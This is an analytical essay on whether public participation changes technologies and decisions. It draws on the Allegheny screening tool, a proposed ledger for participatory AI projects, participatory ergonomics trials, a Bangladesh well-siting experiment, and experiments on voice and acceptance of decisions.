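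Call screeners had the most visible effect on how the tool worked. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 analysis by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. Screeners reduced it to 9% by assessing each case as a whole and making allowances for the tool's limitations. They could do this because they, unlike families, had the authority to disregard the score. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), the tool and the policies introduced with it slightly increased investigations. The chance of an investigation rose by two percentage points for the type of report that makes up about four-fifths of the total.

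The county did consult families about a later programme, Hello Baby, which uses data to identify families and offer them support. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) describes discussions from 2017 onwards with families, peer support workers and others about their comfort with this use of data. These discussions show that consulting families was feasible. The county adds that it incorporated "all input" into the development process, but this can hardly mean that it met every request, since people in such discussions usually disagree. Examples of specific requests and the changes they led to would have been more convincing.

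People can also change the conditions of use through political pressure outside an official consultation. In Detroit, campaigners who failed to stop the renewal of the facial recognition contract in 2020 helped bring about a city ordinance the following year. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. However, it has a large loophole, because the police can bypass this requirement in "exigent circumstances" that they define themselves.

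### Recording what participants change

Uptake of participants' input would be easier to measure if projects recorded it, but Mushkani's 2026 catalogue of 131 participatory AI projects shows that they are far from doing so. Participants were involved in evaluation in 57 projects, in deployment in 33, and in design in only 24, or 18%. A project can count under several stages. Because the catalogue is selective, the share of all AI projects that involve participants in design is probably lower.

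A project can qualify for the catalogue by showing that participants had a way to influence the design, whether or not the design changed as a result. The catalogue gives 98 projects its highest evidence grade and 25 its lowest, but these grades describe how well the sources support an entry, and even a well-sourced entry may not record what participants changed. Only 29 entries give an end date, so it is hard to tell whether a change lasted. Mushkani wants every record to state which decisions participants influenced and how their input reached those decisions, and considers a claim of participation without this information insufficiently documented.

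The ledger that Mushkani proposes would keep this information while a project is under way. Each comment, complaint or other contribution gets an entry recording who made it (under a pseudonym if necessary), what they consented to and whether they were paid. Developers must record each change to the system, link it to the contributions that prompted it, and write a test that shows how the system behaves before and after the change.

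Mushkani gives the example of software that generates pictures of proposed public spaces. A participant notices that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The developers record the complaint, change the software, and save a set of prompts and scoring rules as a test for such paths, which they run on every later version. If an update brings the fault back, the test fails, and a representative of the community can ask the organisation to suspend that function until the developers fix it. Participants whose tests keep catching faults can earn credits, which an organisation may convert into payment.

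The repeated test is the most valuable part of the design, because a later update can easily undo a change made after a workshop without anyone discussing it with the participants. The ledger could also reveal which complaints developers ignored, since those would have no change linked to them, and an auditor could use it to calculate the uptake rate.

Existing projects do not record enough to show whether what participants say changes the technology. Mushkani examined the public documents of four participatory urban AI projects, whose outputs ranged from image collections to planning tools. Three partly explained how contributions had led to changes, and one did not explain it at all. Only one specified how it paid participants. All four had a strong commitment to participation, so ordinary projects probably record less.

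The ledger depends on the honesty of whoever keeps it. Suppose participants raise 20 concerns and developers act on 6, an uptake rate of 30%. If the developers leave out 10 concerns they consider impractical, the ledger will show 6 out of 10, or 60%. Mushkani proposes a log that makes later deletions detectable, but it would not reveal a concern that nobody entered. Participants could also be credited with changes the developers had already planned, because the ledger records only what developers say prompted a change.

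The ledger also works best for concerns that are easy to turn into tests, such as a missing wheelchair path. It is less suited to the Allegheny families' objection to using poverty as a sign of risk, because a system can pass every test of accuracy and still use data in a way they reject. The ledger could record their objection and a request to suspend the tool, but the county would still decide whether to agree. An organisation could also use detailed records to identify and penalise people who complain. Mushkani has shown that the format can hold sample entries, but has not yet tested the ledger in a working public service.

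## Whether fewer people are harmed and the technology works better

A change that developers make to a technology because someone asked for it may still not work. To find out, researchers have to measure injuries, pain or some other harm in places where people took part, and compare the results with similar places where they did not.

Some of the best-controlled comparisons come from participatory ergonomics. Ergonomics is the study of how to fit work to the people who do it. In the participatory version, workers learn the basics, look for causes of strain in their own tasks, such as heavy lifting or awkward postures, and plan changes with their managers and an adviser. This is usually meant to prevent musculoskeletal disorders (pain or damage in the muscles, joints, tendons or back).

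These trials are only indirect evidence about early involvement, because the workplaces were already running. The workers had felt the strain for years, so they should have found it easier to identify than the harms of a technology nobody had used. But the strain was harder to remove because the buildings and equipment were already in place.

### Kitchens, nurseries and hospital wards

In *A randomised controlled trial on whether a participatory ergonomics intervention could prevent musculoskeletal disorders*, Haukka, Leino-Arjas and colleagues (2008) studied 504 workers in 119 municipal kitchens in four Finnish cities. They randomly assigned 59 kitchens to a participatory programme and 60 to carry on as usual. Staff in the first group had 28 hours of workshops over about a year. They spent a month analysing their own tasks, decided what to change first, and kept a diary of the changes.

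The participating kitchens made 402 changes that the researchers judged significant for physical strain or safety, or nearly seven per kitchen. The other kitchens made 80, or 1.3 each. In the participating kitchens, about 41% of the changes concerned how staff organised and carried out the work, and 27% concerned machines and tools. Others were as simple as removing a doorstep or ordering ingredients in different package sizes. Workers said they had developed an "eye for ergonomics".

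Every three months during the programme and for a year afterwards, workers reported any pain in seven parts of the body, fatigue after work, and sick leave. More than 90% replied each time. The researchers found no consistent difference between the two groups, and some of the significant differences favoured the kitchens outside the programme. Workers in the participating kitchens did not find the work physically lighter, and they became less satisfied with their jobs.

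*The effect of training for a participatory ergonomic intervention on physical exertion* (Rasmussen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller and shorter trial with 190 workers at 16 Danish childcare institutions for children up to age three. Workers in the participating group could attend three workshops, totalling six hours, over 20 weeks. Much of the effort went into helping children do more for themselves, such as climbing onto the changing table or putting on outdoor clothes, so that adults would lift and bend less.

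At the end, workers in the participating group rated their exertion 0.2 points lower on a ten-point scale than the comparison group, and their worst pain 0.1 points lower. Differences this small could easily be chance. However, the participating group took about 0.4 fewer days of sick leave a month because of pain, which was statistically significant. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that adults with sore backs can keep working when children need less help. That is plausible, and being able to work despite the pain is of some benefit to the worker.

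The finding on sick leave is less certain than its p-value of 0.01 suggests. Sick leave was one of eight main and secondary outcomes. If the programme had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.01 or lower is about 8% (1 − 0.99⁸). Before adjustment, average sick leave fell by about 0.3 days in both groups, from 0.4 to 0.1 with the programme and from 0.7 to 0.4 without it. The estimated benefit therefore depends on how the analysis adjusted for the groups' different starting points. About a third of the workers also did not answer the sick leave questions at the end.

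A third trial covered 27 departments with 625 healthcare workers at five Danish hospitals, from April 2016 to April 2017. Lifting and moving patients is a major cause of back injuries among nurses. Hospitals have lifts, sliding sheets and other devices for this, but in an earlier survey staff said they used them in only a third of the situations that called for them. Each participating department was asked to send its manager and two to five workers to two two-hour workshops, where they planned how to use the devices more. Their solutions included marked parking places for the lifts, better notes on what each patient needed, and more training.

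The researchers had staff press one of two buttons when leaving a patient's room to record whether they had used the necessary device, and used motion sensors on the lifts and patient transporters to record how often these moved. The sensors showed a larger increase in movement in the participating departments, but the button records showed no difference. Workers in the participating departments reported better guidance on using the devices, but no less pain in the back, neck or shoulders and no fewer back injuries. Only 39% of participants answered the final questionnaire, and the trial was far too small to rule out an effect on injuries. By one estimate, a randomised trial would need more than 10,000 people to show that lifting devices reduce nurses' injuries.

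### Why pain did not fall

In the Danish nurseries, many of the changes may not have happened. Only half of the participating workers agreed that their workplace had introduced new procedures, and attendance fell from 88% at the first workshop to 62% at the last. This explanation does not fit the Finnish kitchens, where 73% of workers attended on average and staff made hundreds of changes.

The kitchen changes may have been too weak. The kitchens had to pay for them out of their normal budgets, so most were cheap, and the programme could not alter the basic design of a kitchen or the amount of work. In about a third of the kitchens, staff had to prepare more portions as the study went on. Experts found less strain in some of the tasks they assessed, but not in all. If a kitchen halved the strain of tasks that make up a tenth of a cook's total load, the total would fall by only 5%, and having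 to prepare 6% more portions would cancel that reduction.

The spread of pain across the body also supports this explanation. At the start of the study, 36% of the women had pain in the neck or lower back, the arms and the legs at the same time. Washing dishes for hours involves bending, twisting, lifting and repetitive hand movements, so putting the sink at a better height would remove only part of the strain. Haukka and colleagues concluded that kitchens might need a much more thorough redesign, involving architects, planners and managers as well as the workers. The people with the most say over a kitchen's layout had finished their work before the cooks arrived, which is an argument for involving cooks during the design, although the trial cannot show that this would reduce pain.

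A more ambitious reorganisation may not be enough either. *Can home care work be organized to promote musculoskeletal health for workers?*, a 2025 report on the randomised GoldiCare trial, found no significant effect on neck, shoulder or lower back pain from changing how home-care work was organised. The estimated differences were below 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. But the workers' average pain scores were below 2 at the start, which left little room for improvement.

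Short follow-up is a reasonable explanation for the nursery results, because a back that has hurt for years may need more than 20 weeks to recover. It is a weaker explanation for the kitchen results, because the researchers kept measuring for a year after the programme ended and saw no trend towards improvement. Even a year would be too short to show whether fewer cooks retire early with damaged joints.

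Workers who have spent a year looking for strain may also report aches they used to ignore, even if their pain has not changed. Suppose that 50 of 100 cooks report pain, and the changes cure 5 of them. If the workshops lead 5 others to report aches they would have dismissed before, the survey still shows 50. Haukka and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Greater awareness might have hidden a small benefit, but the workers also took more sick leave and were less satisfied with their jobs, which suggests that awareness was not the only problem. Two of the cities were reorganising their food services at the time, and adding an ergonomics programme may have overburdened the staff.

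Results can look better when researchers measure hazards instead of pain. In *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Participative Ergonomics for Manual Tasks (PErforM)*, Burgess-Limerick, Egeskov and colleagues randomly assigned 48 volunteer workplaces to a participatory programme or a control group. Nine months later, inspectors estimated that the risk from manual tasks had fallen in the workplaces that had the programme. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that the approach lowers the risk of injury. The results from the kitchens are a reason for more caution, because experts there also found less strain in some tasks, but workers' health did not measurably improve.

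In all of these trials, the comparison workplaces carried on as usual, so they had neither the workers' meetings nor the ergonomics training. If pain had fallen, researchers could not have told whether the cooks' own ideas were responsible or whether changes chosen by an expert would have worked as well. To isolate the effect of participation, they would need a third group in which experts chose the changes.

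### Reviews and newer trials

Reviews of many studies give participatory ergonomics little more support. Sundstrup, Seeberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Rehabilitate Musculoskeletal Disorders Among Employees*, assessed 54 studies of various workplace programmes for people in physically demanding jobs who already had pain or a related disorder. They found strong evidence that strength training at work helped and that participatory ergonomics did not.

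They call evidence "strong" when at least three high-quality studies agreed or, where there were more than three studies, when at least three-quarters of the high- and medium-quality ones did. This method counts studies without combining their data, so several small trials that each missed a modest benefit could count as strong evidence of no benefit. The programmes also differed greatly, and Sundstrup and colleagues advise caution about general conclusions. Rasmussen and colleagues cite an earlier review that concluded participatory ergonomics does reduce pain, although their own result and those of two other randomised trials disagreed with it.

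In a newer review, *Effects of participatory organizational interventions on mental health and work performance*, Sakuraya, Iida and colleagues (2026) examined whether participation improves mental health. They found 14 trials in which researchers randomly assigned whole workplaces or teams, and could combine the data from 8. In most of the trials, workers discussed their working conditions, planned improvements and carried them out.

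For problems such as depression and burnout, the combined effect was −0.04 standard deviations, where a negative number means fewer problems. In a bell-shaped distribution, this would move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to the 48th. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.03. Even the most favourable value would move that worker only to the 46th percentile, so a large average benefit is unlikely. Some trials found less burnout, and others found more exhaustion or stress. Sakuraya and colleagues noticed that the more successful programmes tended to have active, structured participation and to fit workers' needs, but they did not test whether those features explained the programmes' success.

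Results for nurses are more encouraging, though it is hard to attribute them to participation. *Adaptation strategies for nurses with musculoskeletal pain in hospital work*, a systematic review, describes a randomised Spanish trial published in 2019 by Soler-Font and colleagues, with 138 nursing staff in the programme and 119 in the comparison group. The odds of pain in the neck, shoulders and upper back were 63% lower with the programme. When a problem is common, the percentage fall in odds is larger than the percentage fall in the number of people affected. If 40% of the comparison group had pain, odds 63% lower would mean about 20% in the programme, or half as many. The estimate is also very uncertain, and on the same assumption its confidence interval would put the programme figure anywhere from 9% to 39%.

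The Spanish programme combined participatory ergonomics with exercise, dietary advice, support for emotional well-being, and case management for staff who already had pain. *Development and evaluation of a participatory ergonomic intervention for the reduction of work-related musculoskeletal disorders among nurses* (2025) describes a similarly mixed programme of ergonomics training, patient-handling devices, workstation changes, and relaxation exercises. The odds of neck, lower back and shoulder pain fell by more than half among 45 nurses, compared with 30 who did not take part. The researchers drew on a focus group, a literature review and expert advice to develop the programme. They did not fully randomise the groups, and any of the components could have produced the improvement.

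The strength-training result makes exercise a likely candidate. *Effectiveness of Participatory Ergonomic Interventions on Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found the strongest effects in programmes that combined several components, particularly those with exercise. Most programmes had no significant effect on sick leave or work performance, and 13 of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias. The review uses "participatory" loosely, counting exercise classes and educational programmes, which experts could have designed without consulting any nurses.

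Two Australian trials should provide better evidence. Both use a toolkit that surveys workers about physical hazards and stress, then helps a team of them plan changes. *A participatory ergonomics intervention to re-design work* (Davies, Weale and Oakman, 2023) describes the plan for a trial with 18 groups of paramedics in Queensland, with pain after 12 months as the main outcome. The trial ended in September 2024. Its register entry, *Can the work of paramedics be re-designed to improve pain and discomfort?* (ISRCTN, 2021), gave March 2026 as the intended publication date but listed no results when the organisers last updated it in October 2025.

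The other trial involves staff who prepare online orders at 18 shops, 9 of which use the toolkit. Condie, Weale and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of a Participatory Ergonomics Intervention*, expect to publish the main findings in 2028. Their main outcome is how severe workers say the hazards are, and pain is a secondary outcome. They are also studying whether managers' readiness to act affects what gets done. In the Finnish trial, kitchens that were more satisfied with their managers' support also reported better results.

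### Choosing where to put a well

A field experiment in Bangladesh more directly tests the claim about involving people before deployment, because villagers took part in decisions before anyone built the wells. It also isolates the effect of participation better than the workplace trials do, because every participating village got the same offer and only the decision-making process differed.

*Community Participation in Decision-Making* (Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib, 2017) describes an experiment in two regions where most existing wells contained arsenic, a poison that people cannot see or taste in water. The researchers worked with a Bangladeshi organisation that offered each village up to three safe wells if the village paid about 15% of the cost of each. They randomly assigned villages to one of three ways of making the main decisions, which were how many wells to install and where to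 put them.

| Who chose the sites | How they chose | Increase in households with access to safe water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation's staff | Staff gathered information from residents, then fixed the sites themselves | 14 percentage points |
| The village, without rules | Residents decided in any way they liked | 15 percentage points |
| The village, with rules | Residents decided unanimously at a meeting that had to include women and people on low incomes | 26 percentage points |

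These figures come from a draft of the study. According to the abstract of the version published in 2021, reproduced in the AEA RCT Registry, the increase in the use of safe water was about 80% larger when the village decided under rules that limited the influence of elites than when staff decided. Without such rules, the increase was hardly any larger than when staff decided.

According to the draft, staff put wells on public land wherever they could because they worried that powerful families would otherwise take them over. Public land is scarce in Bangladeshi villages, and many of the sites were inconveniently far from people's homes. Residents who decided without rules chose closer sites, but a small group of influential people often controlled the decision. One person also paid the village's entire share for a well more often than in other villages, and households that had not contributed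 then felt uncomfortable using it.

Since everyone at the meeting had to agree, people had to bargain. A landowner who wanted a well nearby had to persuade neighbours that they would be able to use it. Some villages accepted only sites belonging to people they trusted to share, and others got landowners to promise access. Access to safe water rose even among households that did not use the new wells. Madajewicz and colleagues think the most likely reason is that residents also negotiated access to existing safe wells in return for agreeing to new ones that would not benefit them. They found no sign that greater acceptance of the process, or more trust in the organisation, explained the difference between the approaches.

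Experts, not the villagers, had identified the arsenic, and the researchers ran an information campaign in the villages before the experiment. Residents contributed knowledge of where people could conveniently walk and whose land they could enter without embarrassment, which a water engineer would struggle to find out. But that knowledge was not enough, since residents of the villages without rules had it too.

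The experiment measured the use of safe water, not illness, and relied on households' own reports, which may be biased. *Do Community Water Sources Provide Safe Drinking Water?* (Cocciolo, Ghisolfi and colleagues, 2021) combined another randomised experiment in rural Bangladesh with water quality tests, and found that providing community wells reduced people's exposure to arsenic. A process that gets more households to use safe wells should therefore reduce the number of people harmed, though by how much is unknown.

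The benefit differed between the two regions in the experiment, Gopalganj and Matlab. Habib, Madajewicz and Tompsett (2023), in *When Does Community Participation in Decision-Making Improve Outcomes?*, found that deciding with rules doubled the programme's effect in one region but barely increased it in the other. Because the same organisation ran the same programme in both, they attribute the gap to differences between the places. Their evidence for the gap is suggestive. If the advantage of the rules were equal in the two regions, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

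They then looked for village characteristics associated with a larger benefit, and found that the rules helped more where people had less safe water to begin with and where villages were less cohesive. Cohesive villages may already have organised their own supply. Among villages that decided with rules, the use of safe water rose by 50 percentage points in the quarter that gained most and hardly at all in the quarter that gained least. The villages that gained least built no fewer wells, but their wells were badly placed or had been taken over by influential residents.

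Habib and colleagues suggest that opposing a rich neighbour at a meeting can cause quarrels that last for years, so people will risk it only when they badly need a well. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, and the characteristics that the researchers measured predicted the benefit poorly. If the explanation is right, people may make little effort to influence a new technology early on, when designs are easiest to change but harms still seem remote or hypothetical.

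Evidence from the villages suggests that good participation need not be expensive. When villagers decided under set rules, the organisation spent about as much as when it chose the sites itself, though the process took somewhat more of the villagers' time. This approach also rarely led to worse results than the alternatives.

The contrast with the Finnish kitchens fits the earlier finding about environmental decisions that participants' power matters more than how much everyone learns. The villagers controlled the choice that largely determined who could use a well, whereas the cooks could rearrange their kitchen but not change its basic design or the amount of work. But the outcomes also differ in how quickly they can change. A family can switch to a safe well the day it opens, while chronic back pain may persist long after the lifting has stopped, so a trial that gave cooks power over the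 building might still find no reduction in pain.

### Software built with its users

Whether participation makes a technology work better is a separate question from whether it prevents injuries. He and King's *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008) combined 82 studies on the effects of involving future users in developing computer systems. The effects were larger on users' attitudes than on productivity.

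There are good reasons to expect this pattern. A warehouse clerk who helped design a stock-control system may know why one screen requires two codes and mind it less than a colleague who was never consulted, but typing the codes takes both of them equally long. Productivity also depends on training, staffing and whether other departments enter their data correctly, which the clerk has little control over.

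The way researchers collect their data can widen the gap. When employees report both how much they participated and how satisfied they are, a cheerful employee may give high answers to both questions, which creates a correlation even if participation had no effect. Records of orders processed per hour do not have this problem. Without randomisation, it is also difficult to tell whether participation improved the system, because a well-funded project can afford both to consult its users and to build a better system.

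Randomised trials of participation at work deal with that last difficulty, although they concern working conditions more often than software. In the review by Sakuraya and colleagues, the combined effect on work performance was 0.01 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.13). If clerks in those workplaces processed an average of 100 orders a day, with a standard deviation of 20, the best estimate of the effect would be one extra order per clerk every five days.

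## Experiments on voice and acceptance

Researchers can more easily tell whether participation improves people's attitudes when they randomly assign who gets a voice and then ask everyone whether they accept the result. Few studies had done this when Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues began the work they published as *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016). In 2009 they reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 had varied the procedure experimentally, and only three of those examined whether people accepted a decision.

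Most of the experiments use written scenarios. This lets researchers change a few sentences and keep everything else the same, but the decisions in the scenarios don't affect the participants.

### Learning that others had a say

Joseph Arvai asked 378 people about a NASA decision to use a nuclear generator in space, and gave them all the same information about its risks and benefits. Some read that experts had planned the mission, while others read that the plan was based equally on expert knowledge and active public participation. According to the National Academies, people who believed the public had taken part were more supportive of the decision and of similar future missions, although the two groups ranked the risks similarly.

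Arvai (2003), in *Using Risk Communication to Disclose the Outcome of a Participatory Decision‐Making Process*, gives a slightly different account, in which people who read about participation thought the risks lower and the benefits higher. Both accounts could be right if the groups ranked the risks in the same order but one group rated each of them as less serious. The difference matters because both versions described the same generator. People may have assumed that a plan the public had examined was probably safer, which is reasonable only if participants could change the plan. Arvai also found that these readers were more satisfied with the process than with the decision, and Arvai thought it might be premature to treat wider acceptance as the aim of participation.

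Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments on carbon capture and storage, which keeps carbon dioxide out of the air by burying it. Students in Leiden read about a board that would advise the Dutch government on whether to use the technology, and about whom the board had consulted. They then rated how willing they were to accept its advice. The averages below come from the fuller report in Terwel's *Origins and consequences of public trust* (2009).

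| Experiment | Whom the board consulted | Acceptance of its advice (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 students | Environmental and industry groups | 5.62 |
| | Neither | 4.61 |
| 80 students | Environmental and industry groups | 5.54 |
| | Environmental groups only | 4.59 |
| | Industry groups only | 4.54 |
| 83 students, half of whom had read about the technology | Both groups and a sample of the public | 5.67 (informed), 5.25 (uninformed) |
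| | Both groups but not the public | 4.68 (informed), 5.20 (uninformed) |

A full point on a seven-point scale is a large difference. None of these students had a voice themselves, and the scenario in the third experiment told them that they were not in the sample, so being listened to cannot explain why they accepted the advice. They trusted the board more when it consulted widely, and the students who trusted it more were also more willing to accept its advice.

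Consulting only one side was no better than consulting nobody had been in the first experiment. It made no difference which side was consulted, although an earlier study had found that the Dutch public trusted environmental groups more than industry. A developer who invites only friendly organisations can therefore expect little benefit.

In the third experiment, consulting the public raised acceptance by a point among students who had read about the technology, but mainly because informed students reacted badly when the board left the public out. A board that neither informed people nor consulted the public scored 5.20, not far below the 5.67 for a board that did both, so the result is less encouraging than it first looks. These comparisons are rough because each group had only about 20 students. The students were also rating advice the board had not yet given, so they couldn't dislike its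 content.

Terwel acknowledges that the students had no particularly strong feelings about whether the technology should go ahead, and that people's own preferences might matter more on issues they feel strongly about. People living above a storage site would probably have stronger feelings than the students did.

### Genuine voice and pseudo-voice

ter Mors and van Leeuwen (2023), in *It matters to be heard*, asked people to imagine being that resident. In their first experiment, 395 Dutch participants read about a plan to capture carbon dioxide and use or store it near their town. In the second, 240 British participants read about a wind farm. The researchers compared three versions of each story, in which residents had a genuine voice that the developer took into account, only pseudo-voice, or no voice at all.

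Genuine voice raised acceptance of the project, apparently because participants thought the procedure fairer and trusted the developer more. Pseudo-voice did no better than no voice. These results are good evidence for the instrumental argument, but they also suggest that a company will not increase acceptance by holding meetings and ignoring what people say.

This result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which even a hearing after the decision made the procedure seem fairer. But those students spoke too late to affect the decision, whereas participants in the newer experiments read that the developer had disregarded the residents. Real developers do not announce this, so the result applies to people who recognize that a consultation was a sham. A company that hides the sham well might still benefit from the consultation.

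People who dislike a decision readily conclude that nobody listened, even when somebody did. In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016) gave Swedish adults a scenario about a proposal to let more immigrants stay permanently. They varied whether politicians adopted the proposal, and whether the politicians acted without much public debate, followed a public debate closely, or followed it and explained their own views. Listening and explaining made people more willing to accept the decision if they believed the politicians had paid attention. People who disliked the decision were much less likely to believe this, although the scenario gave them strong reasons to do so. A case study of a real local dispute found the same bias.

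A developer who reads every objection carefully and rejects most of them may look, to the objectors, just like one who never read them. A public record of what happened to each comment, such as the ledger Mushkani proposes, might help a little. Jelle Turkenburg studied how new forms of participation affect support for the political system. In the University of Twente's *Citizen participation does not resolve political mistrust*, Turkenburg advises authorities to explain beforehand what citizens can and cannot influence. That should at least keep people from feeling cheated over matters that were never open.

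Pseudo-voice may also make harms harder to find. *Perceptions of pseudovoice*, a Leiden Psychology Blog post, describes a survey at a Dutch healthcare organisation in which employees who thought their manager did not intend to use their ideas were more likely to keep quiet. The survey cannot show whether this suspicion caused the silence, since employees who seldom speak up may also think worse of their manager. If it did, an organisation that consults employees without intending to use their ideas would miss some warnings of harm.

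### When fairness rises and acceptance does not

The experiments described so far suggest that voice increases acceptance by making a procedure seem fairer or its organisers more trustworthy. Liu, Bouman and colleagues (2020), in *Public participation in decision making, perceived procedural fairness and public acceptability*, tested whether perceived fairness links participation to acceptance and found that it did. In two of their three experiments, though, participation had no clear effect on acceptance.

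In Study 1, students read about a plan for a wind park outside the city. In one version the energy company would take all the decisions. In the other, a board would take them, with half its seats for the company and half for groups of citizens, including students. On seven-point scales, the joint board raised perceived fairness from 3.05 to 4.27, a difference of 1.22. Students who rated the process one point fairer also rated the wind park 0.65 points more acceptable. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, which is the amount by which participation should have raised acceptance by way of fairness:

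1.22 × 0.65 ≈ 0.79.

Average acceptance rose only from 4.88 to 5.03. The total effect was 0.14 after rounding and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Subtracting the 0.79 from this total gives a direct effect of −0.65, which offset most of the 0.79. (That it matches the other 0.65 is a coincidence.) This means that among students who thought the process equally fair, those who had read about the joint board found the wind park 0.65 points less acceptable.

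A paper can report that participation raises fairness, and that fairness in turn raises acceptance, even when acceptance did not rise overall, because researchers usually test only whether the product of the two steps differs from zero. Liu and colleagues do report the negative effect that remains outside this pathway, and they warn practitioners that participation may not always help. But a reader who remembers only the pathway will remember a gain of 0.79 points that the students' average ratings did not show.

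Liu and colleagues suggest that people may doubt whether citizens know enough to make decisions about wind parks. This is plausible, since the joint board would decide the park's size and location, but they did not measure these doubts. The negative effect may also be partly spurious. The researchers randomly assigned the type of decision-making, but they could not assign how fair each student thought it was. A student who strongly supports wind power may rate both the process and the park highly, which would inflate the estimate of 0.65 per point of perceived fairness. If each point added only 0.2, the pathway through fairness would contribute 0.24 and the remainder would be −0.10, but the total would still be 0.14. Only the total comes purely from the random assignment, so it is the best guide to whether participation raised acceptance.

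Two of the five items in the fairness score were statements that the process took enough account of public opinion and local interests. Students could agree with these simply because they had just read and understood that citizens held half the seats, so the score may partly measure comprehension rather than perceived fairness.

The analysis also kept only 90 of the 222 students. Nearly all the others had wrongly answered a question about who could take part in the decisions. Dropping people after random assignment can undo its benefit, because the remaining groups may differ, for example in how carefully they read. The pattern of results was the same with these students included, which removes much of this concern. Some of the mistakes were understandable, since "the public" counted as a wrong answer for students who had read about the joint board. Still, if more than half of the students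 could not identify the decision-makers just after reading about them, residents who glance at a leaflet may not notice that a procedure was participatory.

Studies 2 and 3 compared having a say over major aspects of a project with having a say over minor ones, and had no group without participation. The project was a plan to save energy by moving a university faculty's lectures out of the city centre, with classes from about 7 am to 10 pm and some at weekends. Students with major influence would have a say on everything, including whether to move. The others could discuss minor matters, such as whether morning classes should start at 7 or 8, but the faculty had already decided to move.

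| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Joint board or company alone | Major or minor influence | Major or minor influence, with an invitation to sign up |
| Responses analysed | 90 of 222 | 142 of 182 | 129 of 162 |
| Effect on perceived fairness | 1.22 | 1.32 | 0.86 |
| Acceptance per point of fairness | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Indirect effect | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
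| Direct effect | −0.65 | 0.03 | −0.79 |
| Total effect on acceptance | 0.14 | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| 95% confidence interval of the total | −0.41 to 0.70 | 0.22 to 1.12 | −0.77 to 0.36 |

Acceptance clearly rose only in Study 2. This may be partly because students with major influence could still hope to prevent lectures at 7 am, while the others were rating a move that would certainly happen. If so, the gain came more from the prospect of a better decision than from having a voice.

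Study 3 repeated the scenario but also asked each student whether they wanted to attend a meeting about it. Of the 129 students, 104 said no, and major influence no longer raised acceptance. The reason is unclear. Participation may look less attractive when it takes time, but the researchers also varied how much time it would take, and this had no effect on acceptance. The confidence intervals in Studies 1 and 3 are wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate loss.

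### Who decides and who gets their way

Few people in these experiments took part in a participatory process. The National Academies describe an exception, which randomly assigned people either to discuss the subject in a small group or to go straight to a survey on how much they would pay to plant trees that offset carbon emissions. Those who discussed it first considered more issues and relied less on their existing attitudes, but on average they were willing to pay the same amount. Participants in deliberative polls, where random samples of citizens receive balanced briefings and question experts, also change their minds, but they are as likely to become more polarised as less. Taking part evidently affects what people think, but there is no reason to expect their opinions to move towards the organiser's proposal.

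The experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues come closest to the test sceptics would want, because they varied how a decision was made and took account of whether each person got the result they preferred. The 27 main experiments all took place in Sweden. Eighteen used scenarios, typically about whether schools should ban religious symbols. Participants first gave their own opinion, then read that politicians, expert administrators or citizens in a referendum had decided for or against a ban.

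The other nine were field experiments in high schools. The researchers gave each class money, the equivalent of $290 on average, which the class had to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. Students usually discussed the choice for about 20 minutes. The researchers had chosen at random how the decision would then be made. In some classes, for example, the students voted, and in others someone else decided for them.

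Afterwards, participants rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. The table shows effects on acceptance on a scale from 0 to 1, where an effect of 0.10 equals 0.6 points on the original seven-point scale. The last experiment is a later check using a representative sample of Swedish adults.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting one's way |
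| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referendum or experts, religious symbols | 312 adults | 0.10* | 0.40* |
| Experts decide with or without discussion by the class, real money | 118 students | 0.02 | 0.18* |
| Class votes with or without discussion, real money | 96 students | 0.01 | 0.36* |
| Organisers respect the vote or force a second one, real money | 210 students | 0.14* | 0.25* |
| Referendum or local council, ban on begging | 1,001 adults | 0.02 | 0.42* |

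Whether people got the outcome they wanted had a statistically significant effect in all 27 main experiments, while the procedure had one in only seven. The researchers call the effect of the outcome "consistently about twice as strong", which understates their results. The simple average effect was 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, a ratio of about eight to one. In the first experiment, the ratio was four to one.

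Some of the 27 comparisons varied things that have little to do with participation, such as turnout in an election. In the 15 that compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives, the average effect was 0.06 for the procedure and 0.34 for the outcome. A binding vote gives people about as much power as an authority can delegate, so a public meeting is unlikely to have a larger effect. Both effects were smaller with real money (0.02 and 0.21) than in the scenarios (0.05 and 0.39). Several comparisons reused the same participants. Most participants were aged 16 to 19, but the experiments with adults gave similar results.

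The classes in which experts decided are the most relevant to early consultation. A chance to discuss the matter beforehand raised perceived fairness by 0.17, or one point on the seven-point scale, but raised acceptance by only 0.02. The effect through perceived fairness was 0.04 and the remaining effect was −0.03, a smaller version of the pattern in Liu's Study 1. Because the study was small, an effect on acceptance as large as 0.10 remains possible.

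The results also support the sceptics' suspicion that people judge a procedure by whether they get the outcome they want. In 25 of the 27 experiments, participants who got their way thought the procedure significantly fairer than those who did not. In the experiment with 312 adults, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.29 and getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.20, although the outcome is not evidence of how fair the procedure was.

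Procedure had little effect on acceptance unless it was blatantly unfair. When the organisers made a class vote again because they favoured the losing option, acceptance fell by 0.14. This fits the evidence on pseudo-voice, and suggests that openly rigging a procedure lowers acceptance more than improving a decent one can raise it.

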